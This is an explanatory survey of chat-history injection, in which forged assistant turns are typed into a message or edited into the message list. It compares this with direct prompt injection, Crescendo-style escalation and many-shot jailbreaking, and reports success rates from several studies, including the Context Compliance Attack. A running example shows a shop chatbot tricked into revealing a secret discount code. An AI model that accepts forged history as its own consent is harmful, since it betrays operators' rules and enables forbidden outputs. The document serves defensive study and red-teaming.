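# Chat-history injection compared with direct prompt injection and multi-turn jailbreaks

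## How a chat model receives a conversation, and what each attacker controls

Chat-history injection is an attack on a chat model, a language model that answers in conversation. The attacker gives the model a made-up history of messages and replies, and the model answers as if that conversation had taken place. Two related attacks also use only text. In direct prompt injection, a user's message tries to override the instructions of whoever built the application. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce something that the company that made it trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks fit into a single message. Others, called escalation attacks, such as Crescendo, move towards the refused request in small steps over several turns and build on the model's own replies.

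The attacks differ in which parts of the conversation the attacker can write. Someone else can write even the model's turns because of how a conversation reaches the model.

### Why the application resends everything

A language model takes a text and continues it. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that a chat model has no memory of a conversation in the usual sense and starts afresh with every message. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot about a jacket and then writes "and in blue?" The application has to send the model the first question, its answer and the new question together. Otherwise, nothing in the model's input shows that the customer is still asking about the jacket.

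Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the company's API as stateless by default, which means that the caller sends the full history with each request. OpenAI describes its text-generation requests the same way, though it also lets developers store a conversation on its servers and refer to it by an identifier. Anthropic has a comparable feature in beta, which deletes a stored conversation no more than an hour after its last use. Storing the history with the provider doesn't shorten the model's input, and OpenAI still bills all the earlier text in a stored conversation as input.

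Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026) conclude in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* that the chat history is infrastructure that the application stores and feeds back to the model, so anyone who can write to the store can change what the model processes as its own past conversation. They sort attacks by what the attacker must be able to alter: the stored history, content the application fetches (such as a retrieved document), or the current prompt.

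The programmer chooses where to store the conversation history. *When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025) examined 17 plugins that add chatbots to websites. Some kept the history on a server or left it to the model provider. Eight kept it in the visitor's browser, which sent all or part of it back with every new question. On sites that use those eight plugins, the visitor supplies the record of what the chatbot has said.

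### Roles and the chat template

A chat model receives a list of messages as one text. Each message has a role, which labels its source. The usual four roles are system (standing instructions from the application's builder), user, assistant (the model) and tool (the result of a program that the model called, such as a web search). OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, adds a developer role for the application's builder and reserves the system role for OpenAI itself. The application, not the model, sets these labels. A chat template then joins the messages in a fixed format, with markers for where each role's text begins and ends, and the model continues the result with the next assistant message. Models learn what the markers mean because providers train them on conversations in this format.

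*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains what each role marker means. A user marker means that the text comes from outside, may be hostile, and needs an answer. An assistant marker means that the text is the model's own output, which it should trust and continue. A tool marker means that the text is outside material the model should use but never obey. The model still receives everything, including instructions, history and web pages, as one continuous stream of tokens, the word pieces it processes.

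A conventional program would parse such a format strictly and treat anything in the user's field as user data. Wei and colleagues give two reasons why a chat model doesn't guarantee this. The model receives the history and the new message as a single sequence. It also recognizes history by its meaning, so a passage in a user's message that looks like a past exchange can pass for one, even if its format differs from the model's own. Ye and colleagues found a similar lack of strict separation in how models represent roles internally.

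### The instruction hierarchy

The main answer to this problem is training. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) observed that models often gave text from untrusted users and third parties the same priority as the developer's instructions. It proposed ranking messages from highest to lowest priority: system messages, user messages, the model's own outputs, and tool outputs. The model should follow lower-ranked instructions that agree with higher-ranked ones and ignore those that conflict, or refuse if it can't otherwise proceed. For example, if the system message sets up a car salesman bot, the model should speak Spanish when the user asks, but should not become a gardening helper because the user says it is one. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on examples of both kinds of instruction, and its robustness to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although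 the training data contained no jailbreaks.

Providers are still training models to handle such conflicts. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini further on them and raised its average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) disputes that a handful of levels is enough. It points out that special role markers in the chat template encode OpenAI's fixed levels, and argues that agents, which take instructions from many tools and from other agents, need levels that developers can define to suit the task.

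For history injection, the more important point is that the hierarchy ranks text by its label without checking whether the label is true. Wallace and colleagues state that only the application's developer can provide system messages. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* similarly says that Claude treats user messages as coming from the end user and system messages as coming from the operator. Developers should therefore never paste web pages or tool output into a system message, because the pasted text would gain the operator's authority. But when a website accepts the whole history from a visitor's browser, including the labels, the visitor can write system messages too. Kaya and colleagues measured how much the choice of role matters in that case.

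Models respond to more than a message's role label, so they can also reject genuine messages. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 to resist instructions hidden in tool results. The two models can now ignore a genuine system message that comes right after a tool result, because they treat it as untrusted text.

A message in the assistant role may not have come from the model. The *Model Spec* defines assistant messages as text sampled from the model, but it also allows developers to send assistant messages that the model never generated. Anthropic allows this too. Developers have ordinary reasons to do it, such as showing the model a few sample answers or carrying over a transcript from another system. Anthropic's models newer than the Claude 4.5 generation no longer accept a prefill, which is a final assistant message for the model to continue, but callers can still supply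 earlier assistant messages.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* puts assistant messages at the bottom of its order of authority, alongside tool messages and quoted text, which also have no authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* do not mention this order among the changes in the August 2026 update of the *Model Spec*. A forged assistant message can still influence a model without any authority to command it, because the message makes it appear that the assistant has already agreed to something or stated some fact, and a model that continues a text will tend to continue it consistently. The *Model Spec* anticipates part of this problem with a rule that the assistant should not let its own previous messages influence how it interprets higher-level principles. Training on conflicts between instructions seems poorly suited to the problem, because a false record of consent does not have the form of an instruction.

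### Notation, and a shop that guards a discount code

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MT-JailBench*, write a conversation in a form that makes the difference between the attacks easy to see. At turn t the user sends a prompt q_t, and the model M produces the reply

r_t = M(q_t | H_(t-1)),

where H_(t-1) is the history, the list of all earlier prompts and replies from (q_1, r_1) to (q_(t-1), r_(t-1)). Once the model has replied, the new pair joins the list and the history becomes H_t. A turn in this notation is a user message together with its reply; some other studies count every message as a turn. The formula leaves out the system message, which stands in front of the history each time.

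For example, an online shop might run its chatbot on a commercial model. The shop puts a staff discount code in the system message so that the chatbot can recognise it, and instructs the model never to reveal it. A customer wants to get the code from the chatbot.

In the single-prompt attack, the customer sends one message, which claims that the customer manages the shop and asks for the code. The history H is empty, and everything the attacker contributes is in q_1. The customer could also send this message after a real chat about delivery times. H would then contain genuine turns that play no part in the attack. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Dialogue Injection Attack* that earlier jailbreaks of this kind typically assume an empty H.

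The escalating customer works up to the code over several turns. The customer first asks whether the shop ever runs promotions, then what its codes usually look like. Next, the customer asks for help with a note to a new employee about the staff discount, and finally asks the model to complete the note with the code. The customer chooses every q, but the model generates every r, so a refusal at any point could end the attempt or force a change of approach. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the intermediate replies need not be harmful in themselves. They supply context that makes the last request look like the next step in a job already under way.

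With history injection, the customer submits a conversation in which the chatbot has already checked an order number, confirmed that the customer qualifies for the code and offered to display it. The customer's new message simply accepts this offer, which the model never made. The attacker wrote q_1, r_1 and q_2, and the model generates only r_2. On its own, q_2 looks harmless, and the model had no chance to refuse at r_1 because it never received q_1 by itself.

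M cannot look up what it said before, because its only input is the text of the history. If a forged reply and everything around it match a real conversation word for word, the input is identical, and so is the probability of each possible answer. The model itself can therefore resist forgery only by using clues in the text, such as a reply that sounds out of character.

Studies of all these attacks usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or target requests that a judge marks as successful. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of tries an attacker gets and the choice of judge substantially affect which attack has the highest success rate.

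### Two ways to deliver a forged turn

The customer with the invented offer still has to get r_1 in front of the model, and one way is to edit the message list. Anyone who calls a stateless API directly can do this, and this is a normal way for developers to use it. The shop's customer cannot call the API directly, because the shop holds the account with the provider. But if the chatbot keeps its history in the browser and the server accepts whatever history the browser sends, the customer can edit the list before the server receives it. Russinovich and Salem (2025), in *Jailbreaking is (Mostly) Simpler Than You Think*, blame this reliance on client-supplied history, which they say system builders adopted for scalability and efficiency.

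The other way requires only the message box. The customer types a fake past exchange, with lines for both speakers, into one ordinary message and relies on the model to treat it as real history. Meng and colleagues named this dialogue injection, after SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Wei and colleagues call it chat history tampering.

When an attacker edits the message list, the forged reply has a proper assistant label, which the model interprets correctly. The fault lies with the application that let the false label through. When an attacker instead types a fake dialogue into a user message, the application correctly labels all of it as user text, so the attack works only if the model mistakes the forged replies for real assistant turns.

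| Attack | Who writes the prompts | Who writes the earlier replies | What the shop's server has on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | The attacker writes one | The model, if there are any | One message with a suspicious claim |
| Escalation | The attacker writes them all | The model | A true record of a conversation that drifts |
| History injection, edited list | The attacker | The attacker writes at least one | No trace of the forged reply, if the server kept its own copy |
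| History injection, typed dialogue | The attacker writes one real message, with others inside it | The attacker, inside that message | One user message that contains a dialogue |

The last column matters for defence. A history integrity check tests whether earlier turns still match what the server recorded, for example using a stored hash (a short fingerprint of the text) or a digital signature. It can expose an edited list. It can't detect a typed dialogue, because the customer really did send that message, or an escalation attack, because every turn is genuine. Some providers already have parts of such a check. On several recent Claude models, Anthropic ties the model's signed reasoning to the messages before it, so an edit to an earlier message invalidates the reasoning that follows. This doesn't catch a history forged from scratch without signed reasoning, because there is no reasoning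 to invalidate.

### The dispute over names

Researchers disagree on whether history injection is a kind of prompt injection, a kind of jailbreak or both, partly because they define the two terms by different criteria.

Kaya and colleagues distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking by the parties involved. Prompt injection involves three: the model provider and the application's developer, both trusted, and an untrusted outsider. The injection is direct if the outsider is the user, and indirect if the outsider is the source of a web page or document that the model reads for someone else. Jailbreaking involves two parties, the provider and a user who wants to get past the provider's safeguards. Wallace and colleagues draw a similar line, with prompt injection aimed at the application and jailbreaks at the safety behaviour that the model learned in training. On this view, all three attacks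 on the shop are direct prompt injections, because the rule about the code is the shop's. If the customer had used the same forged history to get instructions that the provider forbids everywhere, the attack would have been a jailbreak aimed at the provider's safeguards rather than at the shop.

Ye and colleagues count any attack in which low-privilege text takes on the authority of a more privileged role as prompt injection, including user messages that imitate assistant history to fake prior compliance. The forged offer in the shop meets this definition, but the escalation attack doesn't, because nobody in it pretends to be anyone else. Wallace and colleagues rank assistant text below the user's, and OpenAI gives it no authority, so the definition covers faked assistant history only if "privileged" includes a model's reliance on its own words. That seems a fair reading of what Ye and colleagues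 mean, but such reliance is a different kind of privilege from the right to give orders.

Russinovich and Salem, who work at Microsoft, call the same act a jailbreak, a word they use for any method that circumvents established safety protocols. Their experiments asked for material that providers forbid, so Kaya and colleagues would have to agree with the label in that case. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) classes both injections and jailbreaks as failures of the instruction hierarchy when they lead to behaviour that conflicts with a higher-priority instruction. But Wallace and colleagues had noted that jailbreaks often conflict with no earlier instruction in the conversation. The classification includes those jailbreaks only if the provider's trained-in rules also count as instructions, as they do at the top level of the *Model Spec*.

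Naming the means and the aim separately resolves much of the disagreement. History injection is the means, and it covers any attack that makes a model read forged turns as its real conversation. The aim may be to break a rule set by the developer or the provider, or it may be something else. For example, the attacks that Giovanny and colleagues study try to make a model accept a false statement.

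MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains widely used lists of attack techniques, has an entry with a similar name, *Manipulate User LLM Chat History*, but it covers a different attack. In that attack, an intruder edits or deletes messages in a victim's account so that the victim doesn't notice what the intruder did there. MITRE's *Thread* entry is closer to chat-history injection. It covers malicious instructions that an attacker plants in a conversation and that affect the model's behaviour for the rest of it, though the attacker need not present them as something the model said.

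## Fake dialogue typed into a single message: the chat history tampering study

In 2024 Wei and colleagues measured how readily chat models accept a fake conversation typed into a single message as real chat history. Others had warned that users could imitate a model's chat format, but Wei and colleagues found no systematic study of the problem, and theirs appears to be the first. They assumed a weak attacker who can send a user message but can't edit earlier messages, and who doesn't know the model's chat template or which company made the model.

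The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and several small open models: Meta's Llama-2 and Llama-3, Google's Gemma-2, Vicuna (a version of Llama-2 that other developers trained further), InternLM and ChatGLM2. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so the percentages below describe models from 2023 and 2024.

### Asking the model to repeat its last reply

A model might give a forbidden answer even without a fake history, so such an answer is poor evidence that it took the history as real. Wei and colleagues therefore devised a harmless test called response retrieval. After a real conversation, they send a message that contains a made-up conversation and asks the model to repeat its last reply exactly. Suppose the shop's chatbot really told the customer that the jacket comes in green, and in the typed conversation it says that parcels arrive on Tuesdays. If the chatbot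 repeats the line about the jacket, it has kept its real history apart from the typed one. If it repeats the line about parcels, it has taken the forged reply as its own latest message.

Models tend to paraphrase even when told not to, so the test scores overlap instead of demanding an exact match. For an answer a and a message m, the score is

S(a, m) = (tokens that a and m share) / (tokens in m).

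An attempt succeeds if S is above 0.5 for the forged reply and below 0.5 for the real one, so repeating both replies doesn't count as a success. The response retrieval rate is the share of successes over 100 pairs of conversations. Wei and colleagues first discarded pairs on which a model failed even when they put the second conversation into its history through the API. The rate therefore measures how close typing a dialogue into a message comes to inserting it through the API.

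An automated search produced a set of formats for each model. On average, these formats succeeded on 92% of pairs with GPT-3.5, 88% with Llama-3-8b and 98% with Gemma-2-9b. InternLM-7b was the most resistant, at 77%. Formats taken from other models also worked, with success rates between 62% and 99% in all but two pairings of model and format, where the rate was 1%.

Another experiment by Wei and colleagues helps to answer the objection that a model might repeat the typed reply simply because it guesses that this is the one the user means. They asked models whether they agreed with stereotypes about various groups of people, after two earlier exchanges in which the assistant had agreed with similar statements. Setting this history through the API raised Vicuna's average rate of agreement from 7% to 69%. Typing the two exchanges into a single message also made models agree with statements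 that they normally reject. But when Wei and colleagues kept the same words and blanked out the markers between the turns, only Vicuna-13b's answers still changed much, so the forged replies had to look like turns to have much effect on the other models.

Later work by Ye and colleagues offers an explanation of why a model would accept a format it wasn't trained on. They trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to estimate which role the model assigns to each piece of text. In a short conversation about gardening, the style of the text affected this estimate more than its label did. The probe gave the model's reasoning an average score of 85% for being the model's own reasoning. The score was 83% without any role markers and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text.

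Markers still affect how well the attack works, however. In *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) forged turns inside tool results and found that the attack became much less effective on three of four families of open models when the software encoded the forged markers as ordinary text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found that newer models still make mistakes about who sent a given passage. In their test, which is similar to response retrieval, imitated style and fake formatting each often misled all the models.

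### Forged agreement and forged examples

Wei and colleagues then used typed histories in two ways to get answers that developers train models to refuse. Forged agreement, which they call acceptance injection, makes the assistant appear to have already said yes, as in the shop chatbot's invented offer to display the discount code. Forged examples, or demonstration injection, make the assistant appear to have already done the kind of thing the attacker wants. For instance, the typed history might show the shop chatbot giving codes to two earlier customers. *SoK* (2026), a catalogue of prompt injection techniques, has an entry for a made-up turn in which the assistant has already consented.

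They added these histories to three existing attacks. The plain injection tells the model to ignore its instructions. The role-play jailbreak, then the most popular on a website that collected such prompts, asks the model to play an amoral character. Word substitution replaces the words most likely to trigger a refusal with neutral symbols. For each combination, they drew at least 100 questions from a set of 520 that models ought to refuse. They counted every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack.

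| Attack | Llama-3-8b | Llama-2-13b | Vicuna-7b | Gemma-2-9b | InternLM-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain injection | 1% | 0% | 2% | 5% | 1% |
| with forged agreement | 1% | 0% | 66% | 2% | 83% |
| with agreement and examples | 1% | 1% | 37% | 26% | 88% |
| Role-play jailbreak | 70% | 0% | 84% | 97% | 73% |
| with forged agreement | 80% | 0% | 97% | 97% | 85% |
| with agreement and examples | 65% | 1% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
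| Word substitution | 84% | 68% | 77% | 62% | 95% |
| with forged agreement | 96% | 93% | 85% | 75% | 98% |
| with agreement and examples | 96% | 98% | 94% | 77% | 98% |

Forged agreement raised the plain injection's success rate from 2% to 66% on Vicuna-7b and from 1% to 83% on InternLM-7b. The rate stayed at 1% on Llama-3-8b and 0% on Llama-2-13b, and did not increase on Gemma-2-9b.

In the retrieval tests, Gemma-2-9b treated typed histories as real almost every time and Llama-3-8b did so in nearly nine tests out of ten, yet a forged record of their own consent didn't get either model to answer a plainly harmful question. InternLM-7b was the least likely to treat a typed reply as its own, but its behaviour changed the most. A model can evidently accept a forged turn as real and still refuse the harmful request. Response retrieval measures only that acceptance, and whether the model then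 complies seems to depend on how well it has learned to refuse.

The effect of forged examples is harder to judge because, in this comparison, Wei and colleagues tested them only in combination with forged agreement. On Vicuna-7b, adding the examples lowered the plain injection's success rate from 66% to 37%. Wei and colleagues suggest that harmful content in the examples made the model more likely to refuse. The word substitution results fit that explanation, since the symbols also hid the suspicious words in the examples, and adding examples never lowered the success rate.

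The smaller differences deserve little weight, because with 100 questions a rise from 70% to 80% could be chance. Results also vary between the paper's comparisons. Word substitution with forged agreement succeeds on 96% of questions for Llama-3-8b in this one, but in another it averages 76% and reaches 86% with the best format the search found.

### An attack of its own, or an amplifier?

The paper presents forged history mostly as a way to strengthen other attacks, and this seems right for the better-defended models. On Llama-2-13b, forged agreement helped only when the attack already worked some of the time. It raised the success rate of word substitution from 68% to 93% but left the role-play jailbreak at 0%.

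On the weaker models, forged history worked as an attack by itself. The plain injection almost never worked on Vicuna-7b and InternLM-7b, so almost all of the 66% and the 83% must come from the forged agreement. When Wei and colleagues tried forged agreement with no other attack, it succeeded on about 73% of questions with each of these two models, 92% with Vicuna-13b and 91% with ChatGLM2-6b.

Forged agreement might work because of the dialogue's content, regardless of whether the model treats it as its own history. To test this, Wei and colleagues compared forged agreement with a prompt that used the same messages but openly asked the model to continue the conversation. The open request succeeded on 53% of questions with Vicuna-7b, 77% with Vicuna-13b and 39% with ChatGLM2-6b. Forged agreement did better on all three, by 15 to 52 percentage points. On InternLM-7b, the open request did better,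 at 82% against 73%, which Wei and colleagues attributed to that model's particular weakness to imaginative prompts. When they added word substitution to both methods, forged agreement did better on all four models, by 8 to 16 points. The same messages therefore usually worked better when presented as the model's own history, though an openly fictional dialogue was already a fairly successful jailbreak.

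The best evidence that a forged history can work by itself comes from harmless tasks, which the model has no reason to refuse. In *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection*, Chen and Yao (2024) tried to divert a model from the task in a user's message to a different one. Their attack appends a fake exchange in which the assistant has already handled the user's request, then adds the attacker's request as the apparent next turn. For example, a student could end an essay with a fake exchange in which an automated grader has already given it top marks.

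Chen and Yao removed harmful instructions from an existing Chinese test set and drew 200 of the rest for each platform. They sent these through the ordinary websites of ChatGPT and Alibaba's Qwen, about one every ten minutes. The usual command to ignore the previous text diverted GPT-4o in 78.7% of cases and Qwen 2.5 in 69.3%. A made-up exchange tailored to the user's request raised those figures to 92.0% and 84.5%. A variant that didn't use the model's own chat template diverted GPT-4o in 85.3% of cases and Qwen 2.5 in 76.5%.

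In some of these tests, the forged reply showed the assistant politely declining the user's request and offering help with something else. The attack still succeeded in 89.3% of cases on GPT-4o. So the forged reply doesn't have to show the assistant agreeing to the attacker's request. It can work by making the original task look finished. Sometimes the forged refusal backfired, and the model answered the question it had supposedly declined.

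The experiment doesn't fully separate the forged exchange from the plain command. In two failed attempts printed by Chen and Yao, the request after the forged exchange still tells the model to ignore the instructions above, so at least some of the tests combined the two. The plain command already succeeded more than two-thirds of the time, and the forged exchange added only 13 to 15 percentage points. History injection seems to deserve its own name when the aim is to change the model's task. Against a trained refusal, it more often strengthened other attacks, except on the models that were easiest to persuade.

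### Success without a refusal phrase

Wei and colleagues calculated all the success rates for harmful questions in their table by searching replies for phrases such as "sorry" or "I can't". A reply with no such phrase counts as a success even if it contains nothing useful. The method may also favour forged agreement, because a record of consent pushes the model to open its reply agreeably, and refusal phrases usually come at the start.

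Wei and colleagues checked the problem by having GPT-4 judge whether the replies broke OpenAI's policy. GPT-4's judgments matched the known labels on 95% of a test set of 1,040 replies. It found fewer harmful replies than the phrase search did, by less than 6 percentage points on average and never by more than 15. The two methods disagreed on three kinds of replies: those that accepted the request but provided nothing, those that went off topic, and those that did the opposite of what was asked, such as giving advice on preventing fraud. A correction of that size can't account for a jump from 2% to 66%, but it could eliminate many of the smaller gains.

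Meng and colleagues reject counting refusal phrases because jailbreaks that wrap the request in science fiction are seldom refused but tend to produce impractical answers. They instead used two of Meta's safety classifiers, LlamaGuard-2 and LlamaGuard-3, as judges. Scores still depended on the judge. One of their attacks on GPT-4o scored 53% with LlamaGuard-2 and 74% with LlamaGuard-3.

### Many-shot jailbreaking

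Two forged replies were enough to change which statements Vicuna agreed with. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of hundreds. Their prompt is a long made-up dialogue in which the assistant answers one forbidden question after another, followed by the attacker's real question. The attack became practical during 2023, as the amount of text a model could process at once grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

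The basic version needs API access, but typing the dialogue into a single message may avoid this requirement if the message box allows enough text. Meng and colleagues reported that message limits in web chats ranged from 2,000 tokens for ChatGPT to 100,000 for Claude. The longest prompts Anil and colleagues tried were nearly 70,000 tokens.

On Anthropic's Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect and 256 worked consistently. In a test that asked models yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, around 128 examples were enough to get Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B to give the harmful answers. The examples didn't have to match the subject of the final question, as long as they were varied. Examples from every category except deception still produced deceptive answers, but examples of discrimination alone didn't.

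The effect grows in a regular way. If n is the number of examples, then

−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C · n^(−α) + K.

The left side is the average negative log-probability of a harmful answer, which falls as the answer becomes more likely. C sets how high it starts, α sets how fast it falls with more examples, and K is the floor it approaches. When K is zero, the relation is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. α sets the slope of that line, and C sets its height, which Anil and colleagues call the intercept.

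As an invented example, let C be 8, α be 0.5 and K be zero. With one example in the prompt, the left side is 8, which corresponds to a 0.03% probability of a harmful answer. With 16 examples it is 2, or 14%, and with 64 it is 1, or 37%. If safety training doubles C to 16 without changing α, a harmful answer after one example becomes thousands of times less likely. But the attacker can still reach 37% by using 256 examples instead of 64.

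Anil and colleagues observed roughly this. Ordinary safety training, whether by supervised fine-tuning (training on sample answers) or reinforcement learning (training by reward), raised the intercept but didn't reduce the exponent α. They then trained models on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, paired with harmless answers or with penalties for harmful ones. The intercept rose again, and the exponent hardly changed. After such training, an attack needs more examples to succeed, which may be enough protection for a model that can read only short prompts.

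They suspect the cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Performance on ordinary tasks such as trivia and logic questions followed the same kind of law, and larger models, which learn faster from examples, had larger exponents. If the attack and the ability share a mechanism, it will be difficult to prevent the attack without damaging the ability.

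In-context learning also gives a reason to doubt that many-shot jailbreaking depends on a false history. When Anil and colleagues changed how the prompt labelled the two speakers, the intercept changed but the slope stayed much the same. The model may simply be learning a pattern, regardless of who is supposed to have produced it. But they also found that over many examples, the model's internal representations of unfamiliar speaker labels came to resemble those of the real ones. A long enough dialogue might then teach the model to treat its format as conversation, which would make many-shot jailbreaking a form of history injection.

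Defences that change the prompt gave mixed results. Placing sample refusals before a prompt with 205 examples and questions about deception lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. Placing warnings about jailbreaks before and after the prompt instead lowered it to 2%. Anil and colleagues had not yet tested how much the warnings would interfere with ordinary use. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), adds that the company briefed other developers beforehand and put mitigations in place on its own systems.

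A year later, one member of the original team helped show that training can flatten the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 4,000 examples, which mixed normal conversations with many-shot attacks that end in a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half of the attacks used the model's real role markers and half used made-up ones. Ackerman and Panickssery also simulated a filter that strips real markers from user messages, forcing an attacker to invent substitutes.

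Training reduced the slope on all four test sets and nearly eliminated it on most. In the test that tried to make the model insult users, with 48 examples in the prompt, the share of appropriate replies rose from 4% to 100% according to one judge and from 3% to 97% according to another. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference from earlier findings to the made-up markers in their training data. Without them, the model didn't generalise beyond the attacks it had trained on. If they are right, the model had to learn that a fake conversation can appear in any format, and it would need to learn the same thing to resist Wei and colleagues' typed dialogues.

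The training didn't damage in-context learning on a separate number task, and it made the model less likely to refuse innocent requests. In side-by-side comparisons of long everyday conversations, though, both judges preferred replies from the model without this training. The larger uncertainty is how well the training works against longer attacks. The study used Llama-3.1-8B with a limit of 8,192 tokens, so it couldn't test attacks with hundreds of examples. On the test set where attacks still grew somewhat stronger with more examples, the study estimated that jailbreaks would start to work again at around 256 examples, a prompt about four times longer than the model could take.

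### Starting the model's reply for it

Meng and colleagues argued in 2025 that a forged turn gives ordinary users the effect of a prefill, which normally requires deeper access. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a model continues a prefilled opening as if it had written the words itself. Prefilling is a strong jailbreak because safety training often shapes mainly the first few tokens of a reply. In the text that models learn from, a reply that opens by agreeing rarely turns into a refusal.

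A visitor to a chat website can't write the start of the model's reply, but can forge an earlier turn in which the assistant began to comply and broke off, then ask it to continue. In the shop example, the history would show the chatbot starting a sentence that introduces the discount code, and the customer would complain that the message got cut off. Unlike Wei and colleagues, Meng and colleagues assume that an attacker on a website knows the model's chat template, but they also show that an attacker can often work out which of the published templates a service uses.

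In a single attempt, with LlamaGuard-2 as judge, their version of this attack succeeded on 91% of requests with Gemma-2-9B, 57% with Llama-3-8B, 13% with GPT-4o and 0% with Llama-3.1-8B. They suspect that developers had by then trained newer models to resist prefilling. Ten attempts with reworded requests raised the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B above 40%.

They designed another attack for such models after finding that a harmful answer becomes more likely when harmless text comes before it in the reply. The attack gives the model a word-replacement exercise to finish before it answers, and relies on delay and disguise more than on a reply that has already begun. It succeeded on the first attempt for 65% of requests with Llama-3.1-8B and 53% with GPT-4o, and within ten attempts for 89% and 82%.

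Besides the half-finished reply, the continuation attack's forged history contained a false system message, exchanges in which the assistant promised never to refuse, and a complaint that its last answer was inadequate. Success on Llama-3-8B fell from 57% to 1% without the false system message, and to 14% without the complaint and the forged answer it criticised. On Gemma-2-9B, neither omission lowered success by more than 11 percentage points. The comparison with prefilling therefore fits Gemma-2-9B better than Llama-3-8B, where the attack seems to have needed the authority of a false system message as well.

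The two techniques also differ in principle, because prefilling starts the model partway through its reply, past the point where it would normally refuse. A model given a forged turn and a request to continue has to begin a new reply, which it can still open with a refusal.

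## Editing the message list: the Context Compliance Attack

An attacker who can edit the message list doesn't need the model to mistake user text for real history. In March 2025, Russinovich and Salem tested this approach on models from most of the large developers. Both had helped devise Crescendo, the escalation attack, and they argue in their newer paper that a simpler attack may be enough.

### An offer the model never made

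In the Context Compliance Attack, the attacker sends a history of one exchange, followed by one new message. In the exchange, the user raises a sensitive topic and the assistant appears to answer. This forged answer briefly addresses the topic, signals that the assistant is willing to go further, and ends with a yes-or-no question offering exactly what the attacker wants. In the new message, the attacker answers yes. In the shop example, the forged answer is the chatbot's offer to display the staff code, which the customer accepts.

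The attacker's final message is a single word of assent, which is unobjectionable on its own. The specific request is in the assistant's question, so a safeguard that checks only the user's latest message misses it.

The Context Compliance Attack doesn't need an automated search for effective wording, a persuasive story or several rounds of real conversation, as other jailbreaks do. Microsoft added it to its open-source toolkit for testing AI systems. According to Russinovich's blog post for Microsoft, it runs faster than the toolkit's multi-turn attacks because it sends the target only one prompt. The forged answer is much like the forged agreement that Wei and colleagues typed into user messages, except that it is labeled as an assistant message.

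### Ten tasks and twenty models

Russinovich and Salem chose 11 tasks, each from a different category of content that developers restrict. They ran the attack five times on each task with each model, counted a success if any of the five runs produced the content, and checked all the outputs by hand. Russinovich's post gives the results for 20 models on ten of the tasks:

| Tasks completed, out of 10 | Models |
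|---|---|
| 10 | Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B), Qwen2.5-7B, Yi-1.5 (9B and 34B), Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| 9 | Qwen2.5 (32B and 72B), QwQ-32B, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| 8 | o3-mini |
| 7 | o1, Phi-4 |
| 6 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B |
| 0 | Llama 2 (7B and 70B) |

Excluding Llama 2, the attack succeeded in 162 of 180 model-task combinations (90%). Most successes came on the first run. Sexually explicit fiction was the hardest task. Seven of the 18 models never produced it, and some of the others needed as many as five runs.

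Small differences between models mean little here. The paper and the blog post disagree about some of the results. In the paper, GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini all fail the task that asks for bomb-making instructions, but in the post all three complete it.

Llama 2's zero is too large a difference to dismiss in this way. Wei and colleagues had also found that forged agreement alone never worked on Llama-2-13b. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, however, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-2-7B was also relatively hard to break with single-message attacks, which contain no forged turns. They suggest that the model is simply very conservative, and cite earlier research in which it often refused harmless requests. If they are right, Llama 2's resistance is not specific to forged history, and we can learn little from it about how to resist forgery. Its successor Llama 3.1 completed every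 task at both sizes.

Russinovich and Salem also noticed that once a model had complied on one topic, it could become more willing to discuss related ones, though they give no figures for this. By then the history contains a harmful reply that the model itself generated, so further requests work more like Crescendo than like a forged history.

### What the missing control leaves open

The study doesn't report how the models responded to the same requests without the forged reply. They would probably have refused the most dangerous ones. But the list also includes a rant about inflation full of swearing, and a story in which one man cuts another in a fight. Many models would probably write both on request. All 18 models outside the Llama 2 family produced the rant and 17 produced the fight story, and the study counts each of these as a success for the attack.

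A second control would put the same words into an ordinary user message. Without it, researchers can't separate the effect of the assistant label from the effect of the text, which introduces the topic, narrows the request and makes compliance look like the natural next step. Wei and colleagues made a similar comparison for typed dialogues and found that presenting the dialogue as chat history usually helped, though presenting it openly as fiction already worked quite often. The balance between the two effects may differ for an edited message list and larger models.

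Counting the best of five runs raises the scores too. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^5.

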